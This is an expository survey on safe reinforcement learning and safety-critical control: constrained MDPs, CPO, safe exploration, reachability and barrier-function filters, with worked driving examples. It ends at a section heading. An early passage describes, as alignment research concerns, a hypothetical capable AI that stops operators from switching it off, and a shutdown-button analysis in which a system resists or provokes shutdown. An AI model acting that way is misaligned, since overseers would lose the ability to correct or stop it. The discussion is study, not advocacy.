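# Safe reinforcement learning and safety-critical control as a meaning of "AI safety"

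## Three uses of "AI safety" and the ideas needed to compare them

"AI safety" usually means research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers use the term for very different work, from proofs about aircraft software to arguments about whether humanity could survive the invention of a machine more intelligent than people. Safe reinforcement learning and safety-critical control are at the engineering end of this range. In safe reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error without entering harmful states. In safety-critical control, engineers design the controllers of aircraft, robots and cars to avoid such states.

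Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, explain the basic problem of their field, control engineering, with the example of a self-driving car approaching a line of stopped traffic at high speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can carry the car to a point where braking can no longer prevent one. If the car travels at 30 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 75 metres to stop. With 80 metres left, it can stop if it brakes at once. If it continues at the same speed for one more second, only 50 metres are left, and it will hit the queue even if it then brakes fully. An engineer therefore asks whether the car can still stop, and whether anyone can show that its controller always brakes in time.

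A machine-learning researcher who studies accidents would ask whether training taught the car something that nobody intended. Suppose a neural network learned to drive by copying recordings of human drivers, and the camera image included a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), the network can copy the recordings well by braking only when the light is on. When the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car does not brake for the queue. If the dashboard were masked during training, the same network would drive well.

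That story is an illustration rather than the result of a road test, though *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives it as a classic example. The experimental evidence comes from simulation. De Haan and colleagues added an indicator of the previous action to several video games and simulated control tasks, and the networks given this indicator needed many more demonstrations or failed outright. They also reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the network without it. The spread around both averages was wide (5.72 and 2.55), so the collision counts alone are not conclusive, but the network without the path also did better on distance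 driven and human interventions.

Someone concerned about catastrophe worries less about this car, which can do harm only on the road, than about a far more capable system with the wrong goal. For example, a system that ran a whole country's transport and was instructed to eliminate queues could do so by keeping everybody at home. If it planned well enough, it would also have a reason to stop its operators from switching it off, because it could not eliminate queues once it was off.

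### Origins and typical products

In engineering, "AI safety" means keeping a system out of specified harmful states and providing evidence that it stays out. This usage comes from earlier work on dangerous machines that did not learn. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, place it in a tradition that runs from the structural integrity of aircraft through medicines to computer networks. The mathematics is also old. Bajcsy and Fisac cite Rufus Isaacs's 1954 work on games in which a controller must succeed against the worst an opponent can do. Engineers typically produce evidence such as a flight-test record or a proof that a controller never commands a forbidden manoeuvre. They often gather this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

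Accident-focused ML safety is machine-learning research on unintended harmful behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set much of the field's early agenda and defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. The field's typical product is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which a known failure occurs reliably, so that researchers can compare remedies.

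Catastrophe-focused alignment is research meant to stop advanced AI with wrong or hidden goals from causing a civilisation-scale disaster. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces it from I. J. Good's speculation about machines that design better machines, through the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*. Some authors treat this research as the whole field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for instance, begins its outline of AI safety with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

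The product here is usually an argument, or a test of what a model is trying to achieve. Burden reports one such result about a system with a shut-down button. If the designers set the value of being switched off too low, the system has reason to resist, and if they set it too high, the system has reason to provoke its operators into pressing the button. If they make the system exactly indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and force a shut-down whenever the outcome falls short of the best. This assumes that the system chooses whatever maximises its expected score. Burden points out that humans do not obviously work like that, and that nobody knows whether a very intelligent machine would.

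These uses overlap. Work on badly chosen rewards belongs to the accident agenda, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that it can equally be called hazard identification, a standard task in safety engineering, and it also supplies evidence for the catastrophe argument. One definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) ranges from safe exploration, meaning learning by trial without entering unacceptable or irrecoverable states, to threats to human existence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a broader concept that covers any research aimed at reducing harms from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, which do not fit neatly into any of the uses above.

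People who use the same words also disagree about what safety covers. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, denies that alignment is part of safety. On her account, giving a system the right goals settles what it is for, which engineers call a requirement, while safety concerns the harm a system may do even when it meets its requirements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) likewise holds that definitions of safety in AI seldom match the one used in safety-critical fields. Khlaaf makes a good point about terminology, but the problem that worries alignment researchers remains, since a machine with a badly wrong goal is a hazard on her definition too.

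### States, policies and rewards

Most of the engineering work on learning systems starts from a model called the Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, a state describes the situation at one moment. For the car, a crude state would be its speed and its distance from the queue. An action is something the system can do, such as braking or accelerating. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action, because the same pressure on the brake works differently on ice. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step, higher for better results.

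"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. For this assumption to hold, the designer has to include enough information in the state. If the state held only the distance to the queue, a car 60 metres away at walking pace and another at the same distance at motorway speed would be in the same state, although only the slower car could stop in time.

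A policy is the rule by which the system chooses. In the definitions that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out, it gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from some starting point produces a run of states and actions, and the sum of the rewards along the run is the return. Since chance plays a part, a policy's score is its expected return:

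J(π) = E[ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s₁ and a₁ are the first state and action, R is the reward for a step, and E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error to make this score as large as possible. The program tries a policy, estimates its score, adjusts it and tries again. (The brake-light network learned differently, by copying.)

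Nothing in the formula refers to safety. A crash matters only to the extent that it lowers the reward, so whether the system learns to avoid crashes depends on the designer's choice of R. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and tried eight simple checks on their reward functions. Most of the functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks. In 13 of the publications, the designers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of the results they wanted. One function penalised changing lanes, which also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving oddly.

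Engineers also define a failure set, which contains the states that the designers declare unacceptable. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the queue is zero and the speed is not zero. The car at 30 metres per second with 50 metres left is not in the failure set, but it can no longer avoid entering it. The safe set contains the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. When the engineer asks whether the car can still stop, they are asking whether it is still in the safe set.

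A specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts any violation as a failure. Besides listing bad states, a specification can set rules about the order of events, such as signalling before changing lanes. Khlaaf shows how much precision matters with a pair of driving rules. The ordinary requirement is that the vehicle gets into the right lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is precise enough that one can measure whether a vehicle obeyed it. It forbids the vehicle to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

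Such rules are harder to write outside traffic. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that a driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may be unable to detect that its remark harmed somebody. They therefore distinguish actual failures from situations that the system classifies as possible failures. A safety mechanism inside the system can act only on the system's classification.

### A price on harm and a limit on harm

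The designer of a learning system can specify that a collision is bad with either a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, or a limit, which sets how much harm is acceptable and rules out every policy that exceeds it.

Suppose the reward gives one point for each minute saved and subtracts 1,000 points for a collision. A hasty policy that saves two minutes per trip then scores better as long as it causes fewer than one extra collision in 500 trips, because 1,000 points spread over 500 trips is two points per trip. Raising the penalty to 10,000 moves the break-even point to one extra collision in 5,000 trips. Whoever chooses the penalty therefore accepts some rate of collisions, even if they never calculate it. One of Knox and colleagues' checks is to calculate this break-even point and compare it with the risk that people find acceptable.

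With a limit, the designer states the acceptable rate, and a policy that exceeds it is ruled out however much time it saves. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use limits wherever a requirement is not negotiable. Part of their case is that for some problems no penalty gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a stated level between 0 and 1. The best permitted x is the one where sin x equals that level. Suppose a penalty replaces the limit, so that the task is to minimise cos x plus c times sin x. For any c below 1 the answer is x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for any c above 1 it is x = 0, which is needlessly cautious. At c = 1 the two extremes tie, so no value of c gives the correct point.

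They also object to the work of finding the right penalty. In one experiment, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that left a network with about half of its parameters, whereas a method that works with the limit directly can do this in one. Their last argument, perhaps the most important for safety, is about accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit and see when a developer relaxes it. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

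Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit mere preferences, and that a limit met on the training data may be violated on new data. Limits also do not help with harms that nobody anticipated. Amodei and colleagues argue that a designer can penalise a robot for knocking over a vase but cannot list every similar thing it should avoid damaging, and this problem applies equally to failure sets.

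Limits also differ in strictness. A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a second signal, cost, whose expected total must stay under a limit, so a CMDP that limits collisions still permits some. A stricter kind of limit forbids ever entering the failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac mean this stricter kind when they define safety as the continued satisfaction of people's critical needs.

### What each kind of evidence can show

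Bajcsy and Fisac prove a theorem about safety filters, run-time components that replace a proposed action when it would take the system out of the safe set. If the system starts in a state from which its fallback policy can keep it safe, and the filter's monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will keep working, then the system never enters the failure set, whatever its ordinary policy proposes. The theorem also assumes that people act within stated bounds, so the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a driver acts outside them.

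Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a system meets a specification. Each proof covers one property of one system. For example, engineers might prove that the car's program commands full braking whenever the queue is within a certain distance. That proof would not cover a camera that fails to detect the queue, or a later version of the program.

Engineers use simulation when they cannot prove a system safe and road tests are too dangerous, which Corso and colleagues say is often the case for complex autonomous systems. Their survey distinguishes searching for any failure from searching for the most likely one. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, separates such sampling methods from formal ones. That separation is sensible because a search that finds no crash covers only the scenarios it tried, under the simulator's physics, although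 a search that finds one does show that the simulated car can crash.

An operating record provides evidence from the real world, but only about the past. Even 3,000 trips without a collision are weak evidence of a very low collision rate, because a car that crashes on average once in 1,000 trips would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a crash. The calculation assumes that the trips were independent and that future roads and weather will resemble past ones.

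Experiments on language models show how particular models behaved on particular inputs, and applying the results to other models requires further argument. The strength of a published argument depends on its premises. Counts of the literature can show what researchers call "AI safety" but not whether any system is safe, and they depend heavily on which sources are searched. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched mainly peer-reviewed papers for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where some communities hold much of their discussion of AI safety.

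## Theory: learning under a limit on expected harm

Most theory of safe reinforcement learning starts from the constrained MDP. For a car, the cost of a step could be 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. If J_C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, just as J(π) is its expected return, the problem is:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the limit the designer sets, and a policy that satisfies it is called feasible. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. When runs have no fixed end, researchers usually keep both totals finite by discounting, which multiplies the reward or cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

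### Finding the best policy within the limit

Suppose a delivery car chooses between two routes on every trip. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a collision probability of 0.02. The slow route earns 6 and has a collision probability of 0.001. The designer allows at most 0.005 expected collisions per trip. Always taking the fast route exceeds this limit fourfold, while always taking the slow route stays well within it.

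The car can do better by choosing its route at random. If it takes the fast route with probability p, its expected harm is 0.02p + 0.001(1 − p), which reaches the limit of 0.005 when p is 4/19, or about 21 per cent. Expected reward rises with p, so this is the best choice within the limit, with an expected reward of about 6.84.

Altman showed that if a CMDP has finitely many states and actions and at least one feasible policy, it has a best policy that applies the same rule at every step, though the rule may involve chance. Kushwaha and colleagues link the need for chance to having several limits at once. In the two-route example, however, the best policy needs chance even with one limit, because the only feasible policy without chance is to take the slow route every time.

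This calculation is a small linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. For a larger CMDP, the unknowns are the numbers x(s,a), each of which is the expected number of times, after discounting, that the system is in state s and takes action a. Expected reward and expected cost are complicated functions of the policy, but they are simple sums over x:

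maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

In the last line, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the moves into it. Without this constraint, the programme could put all its weight on a rewarding state that the system can seldom reach. Once a standard solver has found the best x, the resulting policy is to take action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

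The method gives an exact answer, but it requires knowing the true transition probabilities and solving for one unknown per state-action pair. Ten sensor readings, each rounded to one of ten values, already produce ten billion possible states.

The Lagrangian method avoids listing the states. It turns the limit back into a penalty, but one that changes during training. For a multiplier λ of zero or more, define

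L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

With λ fixed, making L as large as possible is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step earns r − λc, so any existing training program can do it. The program then compares the policy's cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d))

The step size α controls how fast λ moves. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is slack.

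In the two-route example, the fast route scores 10 − 0.02λ and the slow route scores 6 − 0.001λ, leaving out the shared term λd. The scores are equal when λ is 4/0.019, or about 210.5. At the best policy, λ is the rate at which reward rises as the limit is relaxed, so relaxing the limit by 0.001 would increase the car's expected reward by about 0.21 per trip. At this multiplier, L is 6.84 for either route, the same as the reward in the linear programme. Altman's theory gives conditions under which the two methods must agree.

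A designer who fixed a penalty would never find the 21 per cent policy. With any penalty below 210.5 the car always takes the fast route, and with any penalty above it the car always takes the slow one. At exactly 210.5 every mixture of the two scores the same, so the score can't identify the right one. Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example has a similar gap. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a practical version of the problem in a simulated four-legged robot, which built up very high costs at a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a penalty of 5.

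The moving multiplier finds the right proportion, but only as an average over many rounds. Suppose that λ starts at zero, α is 1,000, and the program finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. The fast route exceeds the limit by 0.015, so λ rises by 15 a round and reaches 225 after 15 rounds. The car then switches to the slow route, which is 0.004 below the limit, and λ falls by 4 a round until the fast route is better again. From then on the process repeats every 19 rounds, with four rounds on the fast route and 15 on the slow one, so the average is exactly 4/19. But no round uses the 21 per cent policy, and in each of the four fast rounds the car has four times the permitted collision rate. Anyone who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a car that always takes the same route.

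This arithmetic does not hold exactly for large neural networks, but the same problem occurs. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) observe in *CSPO* that methods of this kind often correct violations late, which leads to oscillation and long periods over the limit.

### What a limit on the average permits

Over a million trips, the best policy in the example causes about 5,000 collisions, which satisfies the designer's limit of 0.005 collisions per trip. About 210,500 of the trips take the fast route and cause about 4,210 of the collisions, and the remaining trips cause about 790. A claim that a system satisfies its safety constraint therefore means little to anyone who does not know the limit and what counts as a cost.

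The average also combines situations with very different risks. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that a limit on expected cost can allow dangerous behaviour in states the system rarely visits. Suppose one trip in a hundred is icy. A car that crashed on 40 per cent of icy trips and on 0.1 per cent of the others would have an average collision rate of 0.00499, just inside the limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, identify a related problem in training language models, which they call "safety compensation".

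Discounting can hide even more. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 600 adds only about 0.0024 to the total cost. A policy certain to crash at that step, but harmless before it, would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.005. If the controller acts ten times a second, the crash comes one minute into the drive. Discounting is hard to defend for injuries a minute apart, though it makes sense for money, which is worth more today than next year. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists the average cost per step as an alternative, which treats early and late harm alike.

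### Stricter limits

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit, some of which apply to averages and others to every run or every step. The choice matters even for two routes:

| What the designer limits | Consequence in the two-route example |
|---|---|
| Expected collisions per trip, at most 0.005 | The car takes the fast route on 21% of trips |
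| Probability of any collision in 100 trips | This is 9.5% even if the car always takes the slow route |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | This is 0.5 for the 21% policy and 0.1 for the slow route |
| Expected cost of every single action, at most 0.005 | The car may take only the slow route |
| Any collision at all, with probability zero | No policy is feasible |

A limit on the probability of any violation is closer to what most people mean by safety than a limit on expected harm. The probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of visits, so a designer who keeps the undiscounted expected number below 0.005 also keeps the probability below 0.005. But this can be needlessly strict. A policy that enters an unsafe region on one run in a thousand and stays there for 50 steps has a violation probability of only 0.001, but its expected number of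 visits is 0.05, ten times the limit.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derive bounds showing that limits on the probability of any violation during a run offer a better trade-off between reward and safety than cumulative limits. Such limits have been harder to train with because there was no explicit formula for how the probability changes as the policy changes. Chen and colleagues give one, then an improved version with less random error. However, once a run contains one violation, further violations in that run do not change the probability, so the limit gives the system no incentive to avoid them.

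Where harms differ in size, designers can limit the average harm over the worst runs, a measure called conditional value at risk. If one policy does 0.01 units of damage on every trip and another does 10 units on one trip in a thousand, they have the same expected damage, but their averages over the worst 1 per cent of trips are 0.01 and 1. For a harm that either happens or does not, such as a collision in the two-route example, limiting this measure is mostly the same as setting a tighter limit on the probability. The measure is also hard to optimise. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several earlier methods guarantee only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve.

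When a limit applies at every step, safe moments cannot offset dangerous ones. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples a robot arm's maximum torque, a car's minimum distance from other vehicles and a drone's permitted altitude range. In each case a single violation can do irreversible damage. They add that learning under such limits is difficult and that engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

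A limit on a whole run can also become a limit at every step. Wachi and colleagues do this by tracking how much of the limit remains. If a drone may be in strong wind for at most 10 seconds of a flight, the designer adds the remaining seconds to the state and forbids any action that would exceed them. The conversion works when the limit must hold on every run, not just on average. An average limit would allow one flight 20 seconds in strong wind if another had none.

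Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter limits usually reduce reward. In the example, banning the fast route lowers the car's reward from 6.84 to 6, and banning every possible collision leaves it no permitted route. For limits on expected cost, most of the guarantees Wachi and colleagues list for algorithms that learn by acting apply only after training has converged, and several of the best-known algorithms have no guarantee. Most of the algorithms they list for limits at every step have guarantees during training too.

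### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was the first general method to guarantee that expected cost stays within the limit, or close to it, at every update of a neural network policy. Achiam and colleagues designed it to avoid the slow adjustment of the Lagrange multiplier. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at each update, using the current estimates of reward and cost, so the penalty can rise without repeated violations.

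Each update starts with a batch of runs under the current policy. The program uses these runs to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the total reward and cost. It assumes that the new policy would visit the same states in the same proportions as the old one, since it only has data from the old runs. It then looks for the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within d and the new action probabilities close to the old ones. The permitted distance, δ, defines a "trust region" within which the program treats its estimates as usable.

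The assumption about states is never exactly right, because a car that brakes earlier also reaches different places. Achiam and colleagues prove how large the resulting error can be:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. A smaller δ reduces the possible excess over the limit, but the bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the theorem still holds but guarantees very little about safety, because it allows an excess of about 70, and a system that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of only 100.

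This is a worst-case bound, so the real excess may be much smaller. CPO usually stayed near the limit in Achiam and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, but this is an empirical result that the theorem does not explain. They also derive a more cautious update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit if the starting policy does. They set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

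The working program departs further from the theorem. Solving the update exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so the program uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance between policies. It estimates all of these from its batch of runs. Before accepting an update, it shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the limit, but the estimates can be wrong. At a collision rate of 0.005, a batch of 100 trips has a 61 per cent chance of containing no collisions, in which case a program relying on that batch alone would estimate the cost as zero.

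Sometimes an error puts the policy so far over the limit that no permitted step can bring it back. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by including in the cost a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Both repairs are sensible, but the proof assumes exact quantities and covers neither repair. This is probably why Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, although Achiam and colleagues say it has one.

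Later researchers have tried to fix the same weakness. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization*, attribute infeasible policies during training to poor starting points and approximation errors, and combine a trust region with penalties. Milosevic et al. (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only feasible ones. In theory this guarantees that the policy satisfies the limit throughout training, but in their experiments it only reduced violations, which suggests that estimation errors still matter.

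### Violations while the system is still learning

If nobody knows the collision rates of the two routes, the car can learn them only by driving. Theorists ask how far a learner must exceed the limit before it has learned enough. They usually divide training into episodes, such as single trips, and measure how much the expected harm of each episode's policy exceeds the limit. Only this excess counts as a violation, so a learner with no violations could still cause the 5,000 collisions that the limit permits.

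The total violation also depends on how researchers add it up. In older results, harm below the limit in one episode offsets harm above it in another, so the oscillating multiplier has no net violation over its 19-round cycle. A stricter measure counts only the harm above the limit. Under that measure each cycle adds 0.06, so the total grows for as long as training continues.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, use the stricter measure. Their algorithm aims well below the limit at first, when its estimates are poor, and reduces this safety margin as data accumulate. It also adds terms to the objective that damp the oscillation. They prove that the total violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T grows, increasing only by logarithmic factors, and that the latest policy converges, so there is no need to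 average over earlier ones. For earlier algorithms with a converging final policy, the violation bounds grew almost in proportion to T, as T^0.93 or T^(6/7). The new algorithm gives up some reward in exchange, and the bound on this loss grows as T^(5/6).

The proof applies to finite CMDPs with episodes of fixed length. It assumes that some policy, which the learner need not know, keeps expected harm below the limit by some margin. For the two routes, this holds at a limit of 0.005 but fails at 0.001, because only the slow route is then feasible and it has no margin. The algorithm also uses the size of the margin to set the range of its multiplier, so a designer must know something about how safe the unknown policy is, which may be difficult in a new environment.

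*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that a learner can have zero violation from the first episode, provided that its statistical estimates are all within their error margins, which happens with high probability. The learner starts by mixing a policy that is known to be safe with one it wants to explore, and it assumes the worst about the latter. If the known policy costs β, the worst possible cost is L and the limit is α, it uses the known policy with a probability λ₀ large enough that

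λ₀β + (1 − λ₀)L ≤ α

If the car knows only the slow route, and a collision on the fast route is assumed to be certain, this allows the car to try the fast route on about one trip in 250. Even if every one of those trips ended in a crash, the theorem's limit on expected harm would not be violated.

A learner without a known safe policy may have to accept some violations at first. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits learning into an estimation phase with bounded total violation and a later phase with no violations, again with high probability. The bound on the number of episodes in the first phase grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in an episode, the square of the number of states, and the number of actions. For ten steps, 100 states and four actions, these factors multiply to 400 million, and the bound contains other factors. Running that many episodes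 might be possible in a simulator, but not with a real car.

Some recent work applies the stricter kinds of limit during training. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), cost below the limit at one step cannot offset cost above it at another. The learner may still break the limit while it explores, but the theory bounds the total excess, assuming only that some unknown safe policy exists from the starting state. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, aim for zero cost with neural networks. They find that existing methods often fail to approach zero or become too cautious to do the task. Each of their updates achieves a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction and uses the rest of the step to improve reward. This guarantees progress towards safety even if the policy is not yet safe.

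*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also moves a policy towards the feasible set gradually, because forcing it there at once works badly early in training, when the learner does not yet know where the limits lie. The method first solves a simplified problem whose solution is guaranteed to move towards the feasible set, then trains a neural network to copy that solution. Mattick and colleagues prove that incremental systems of this kind converge to the safe set. The theorem allows violations before convergence, and the quality of the final network also depends on how well it copies the solution. SafeMPO is therefore better suited to training in a simulator than on a road.

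*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that requires safety in every episode and starts with more knowledge to achieve it. The system begins with a cautious policy, which may come from earlier data or a simulator and need not perform well. It then learns a model of its surroundings and tracks how uncertain that model is. It explores actions that might turn out well, but returns to the cautious policy when the model's pessimistic forecast comes too close to the limit. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that the best policy stays strictly inside the limit. If the cautious policy is less safe than its designers believed, the system may have no safe policy to return to.

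## Theory: safe states, safe exploration and run-time overrides

A limit on expected harm still allows some collisions. To prevent them all, engineers must keep the system inside its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards stopped traffic 45 metres ahead, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. From a speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres here, so it has 5 metres to spare.

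The car's computer chooses an action every half second. If the car coasts for one step, it covers 10 metres at the same speed, which leaves 35 metres when it needs 40 to stop. A collision is then certain, though it hasn't happened yet. If the car brakes instead, it covers about 9.4 metres and slows to 17.5 metres per second. It then has about 35.6 metres left and needs 30.6 to stop, so it still has 5 metres to spare. A safety filter that checks the stopping distance one step ahead blocks coasting and allows braking, while a filter that checked only for collisions would allow both.

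*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses "safe set" more broadly, for any set of states that contains no failure state and inside which some policy can keep the system forever. A computer can therefore guarantee safety for all future time by checking at each step only that the next state is in the set, because a safe way to continue exists from every state in it.

A system has many safe sets, and some are useless. The states in which a car stands still, clear of any obstacle, form a safe set, but a car confined to it cannot move. Hsu and colleagues recall early driverless prototypes that ended up taking the exit ramp because they could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. The largest safe set, which is what "safe set" has meant until now, excludes only the states in which failure is unavoidable. A filter based on this set overrides an action only if it would take the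 system out of the set. Hsu and colleagues show that a system with such a filter can still achieve the best performance that safety permits, whatever its task. A designer could then let an ordinary learning program experiment freely behind the filter, but the largest safe set is difficult to compute.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. The designer first defines a margin g(x) that is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it. For the car, g is the distance to the queue. The method then computes a safety value V(x), the smallest margin that will occur from state x onwards under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

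The car's best option is to brake fully, and its margin is smallest when it comes to rest, so V is the gap minus v²/10. That gives 5 in the starting state, 5 after a step of braking and −5 after a step of coasting.

Few systems have such a simple formula. A program usually works backwards from a future time instead, using the rule

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}( f(x, u, d) ) }

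Here f gives the next state, u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch. The rule picks the best action against the worst disturbance, and the outer minimum keeps the smallest margin along the trajectory. The program starts with V equal to g at the final time and repeats the rule until the values stop changing.

For the car at 45 metres, the value is 45 with no lookahead, 35.6 with one step and 27.5 with two. It settles at 5 after eight steps, when the car has had time to stop. Too short a lookahead can make a state seem safe when failure is already unavoidable. At 35 metres and 20 metres per second, for example, the value is positive for the first five steps and turns negative at the sixth.

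The program stores V on a grid covering all the states. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, but a drone has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but a filter that relies only on such an estimate cannot guarantee safety, because the estimate may be wrong.

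### Control barrier functions

The reachability filter lets the car continue as it likes until the last possible moment and then brakes fully. Near the edge of the safe set, it can also switch rapidly between the ordinary policy and the override. A control barrier function avoids this by intervening earlier and more gently. The designer supplies a function h(x) that is zero or more on a chosen safe set, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

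ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action u, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The system may approach the edge of the set quickly while far away but must slow its approach as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall.

For the car, let h be the spare distance (the gap minus v²/10) and let α(h) = h. If the car's acceleration is a, then ḣ = −v − va/5. At 20 metres per second, the condition becomes a ≤ (h − 20)/4. The car may coast when the gap is 60 metres. It must brake at a minimum of 2.5 metres per second squared when the gap is 50 metres, 3.75 when it is 45 metres, and the full 5 when it is 40 metres and there is no spare distance.

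The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the ordinary policy proposed. If the policy proposes coasting with 45 metres left, the smallest correction is to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. Half a second later the car has 35.5 metres left and needs 32.9 to stop. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding this correction is a quadratic programme, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step.

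The filter therefore takes little computation to run, but finding h can be hard. If the designer chose the gap alone as h, its rate of change would be −v whatever the brakes did. At 20 metres per second and 10 metres from the queue, the condition would require −20 to be at least −10, which no action could satisfy. A valid h has to account for stopping distances and the limits of the brakes. The methods that Hsu and colleagues review for finding barrier functions work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. Where the reachability value V is smooth, it is also a valid barrier function, but computing it requires the grid again. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) describes a practical compromise in which engineers construct a barrier function for a simplified model of a robot and use it to derive one for the full robot.

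### Shields from temporal-logic rules

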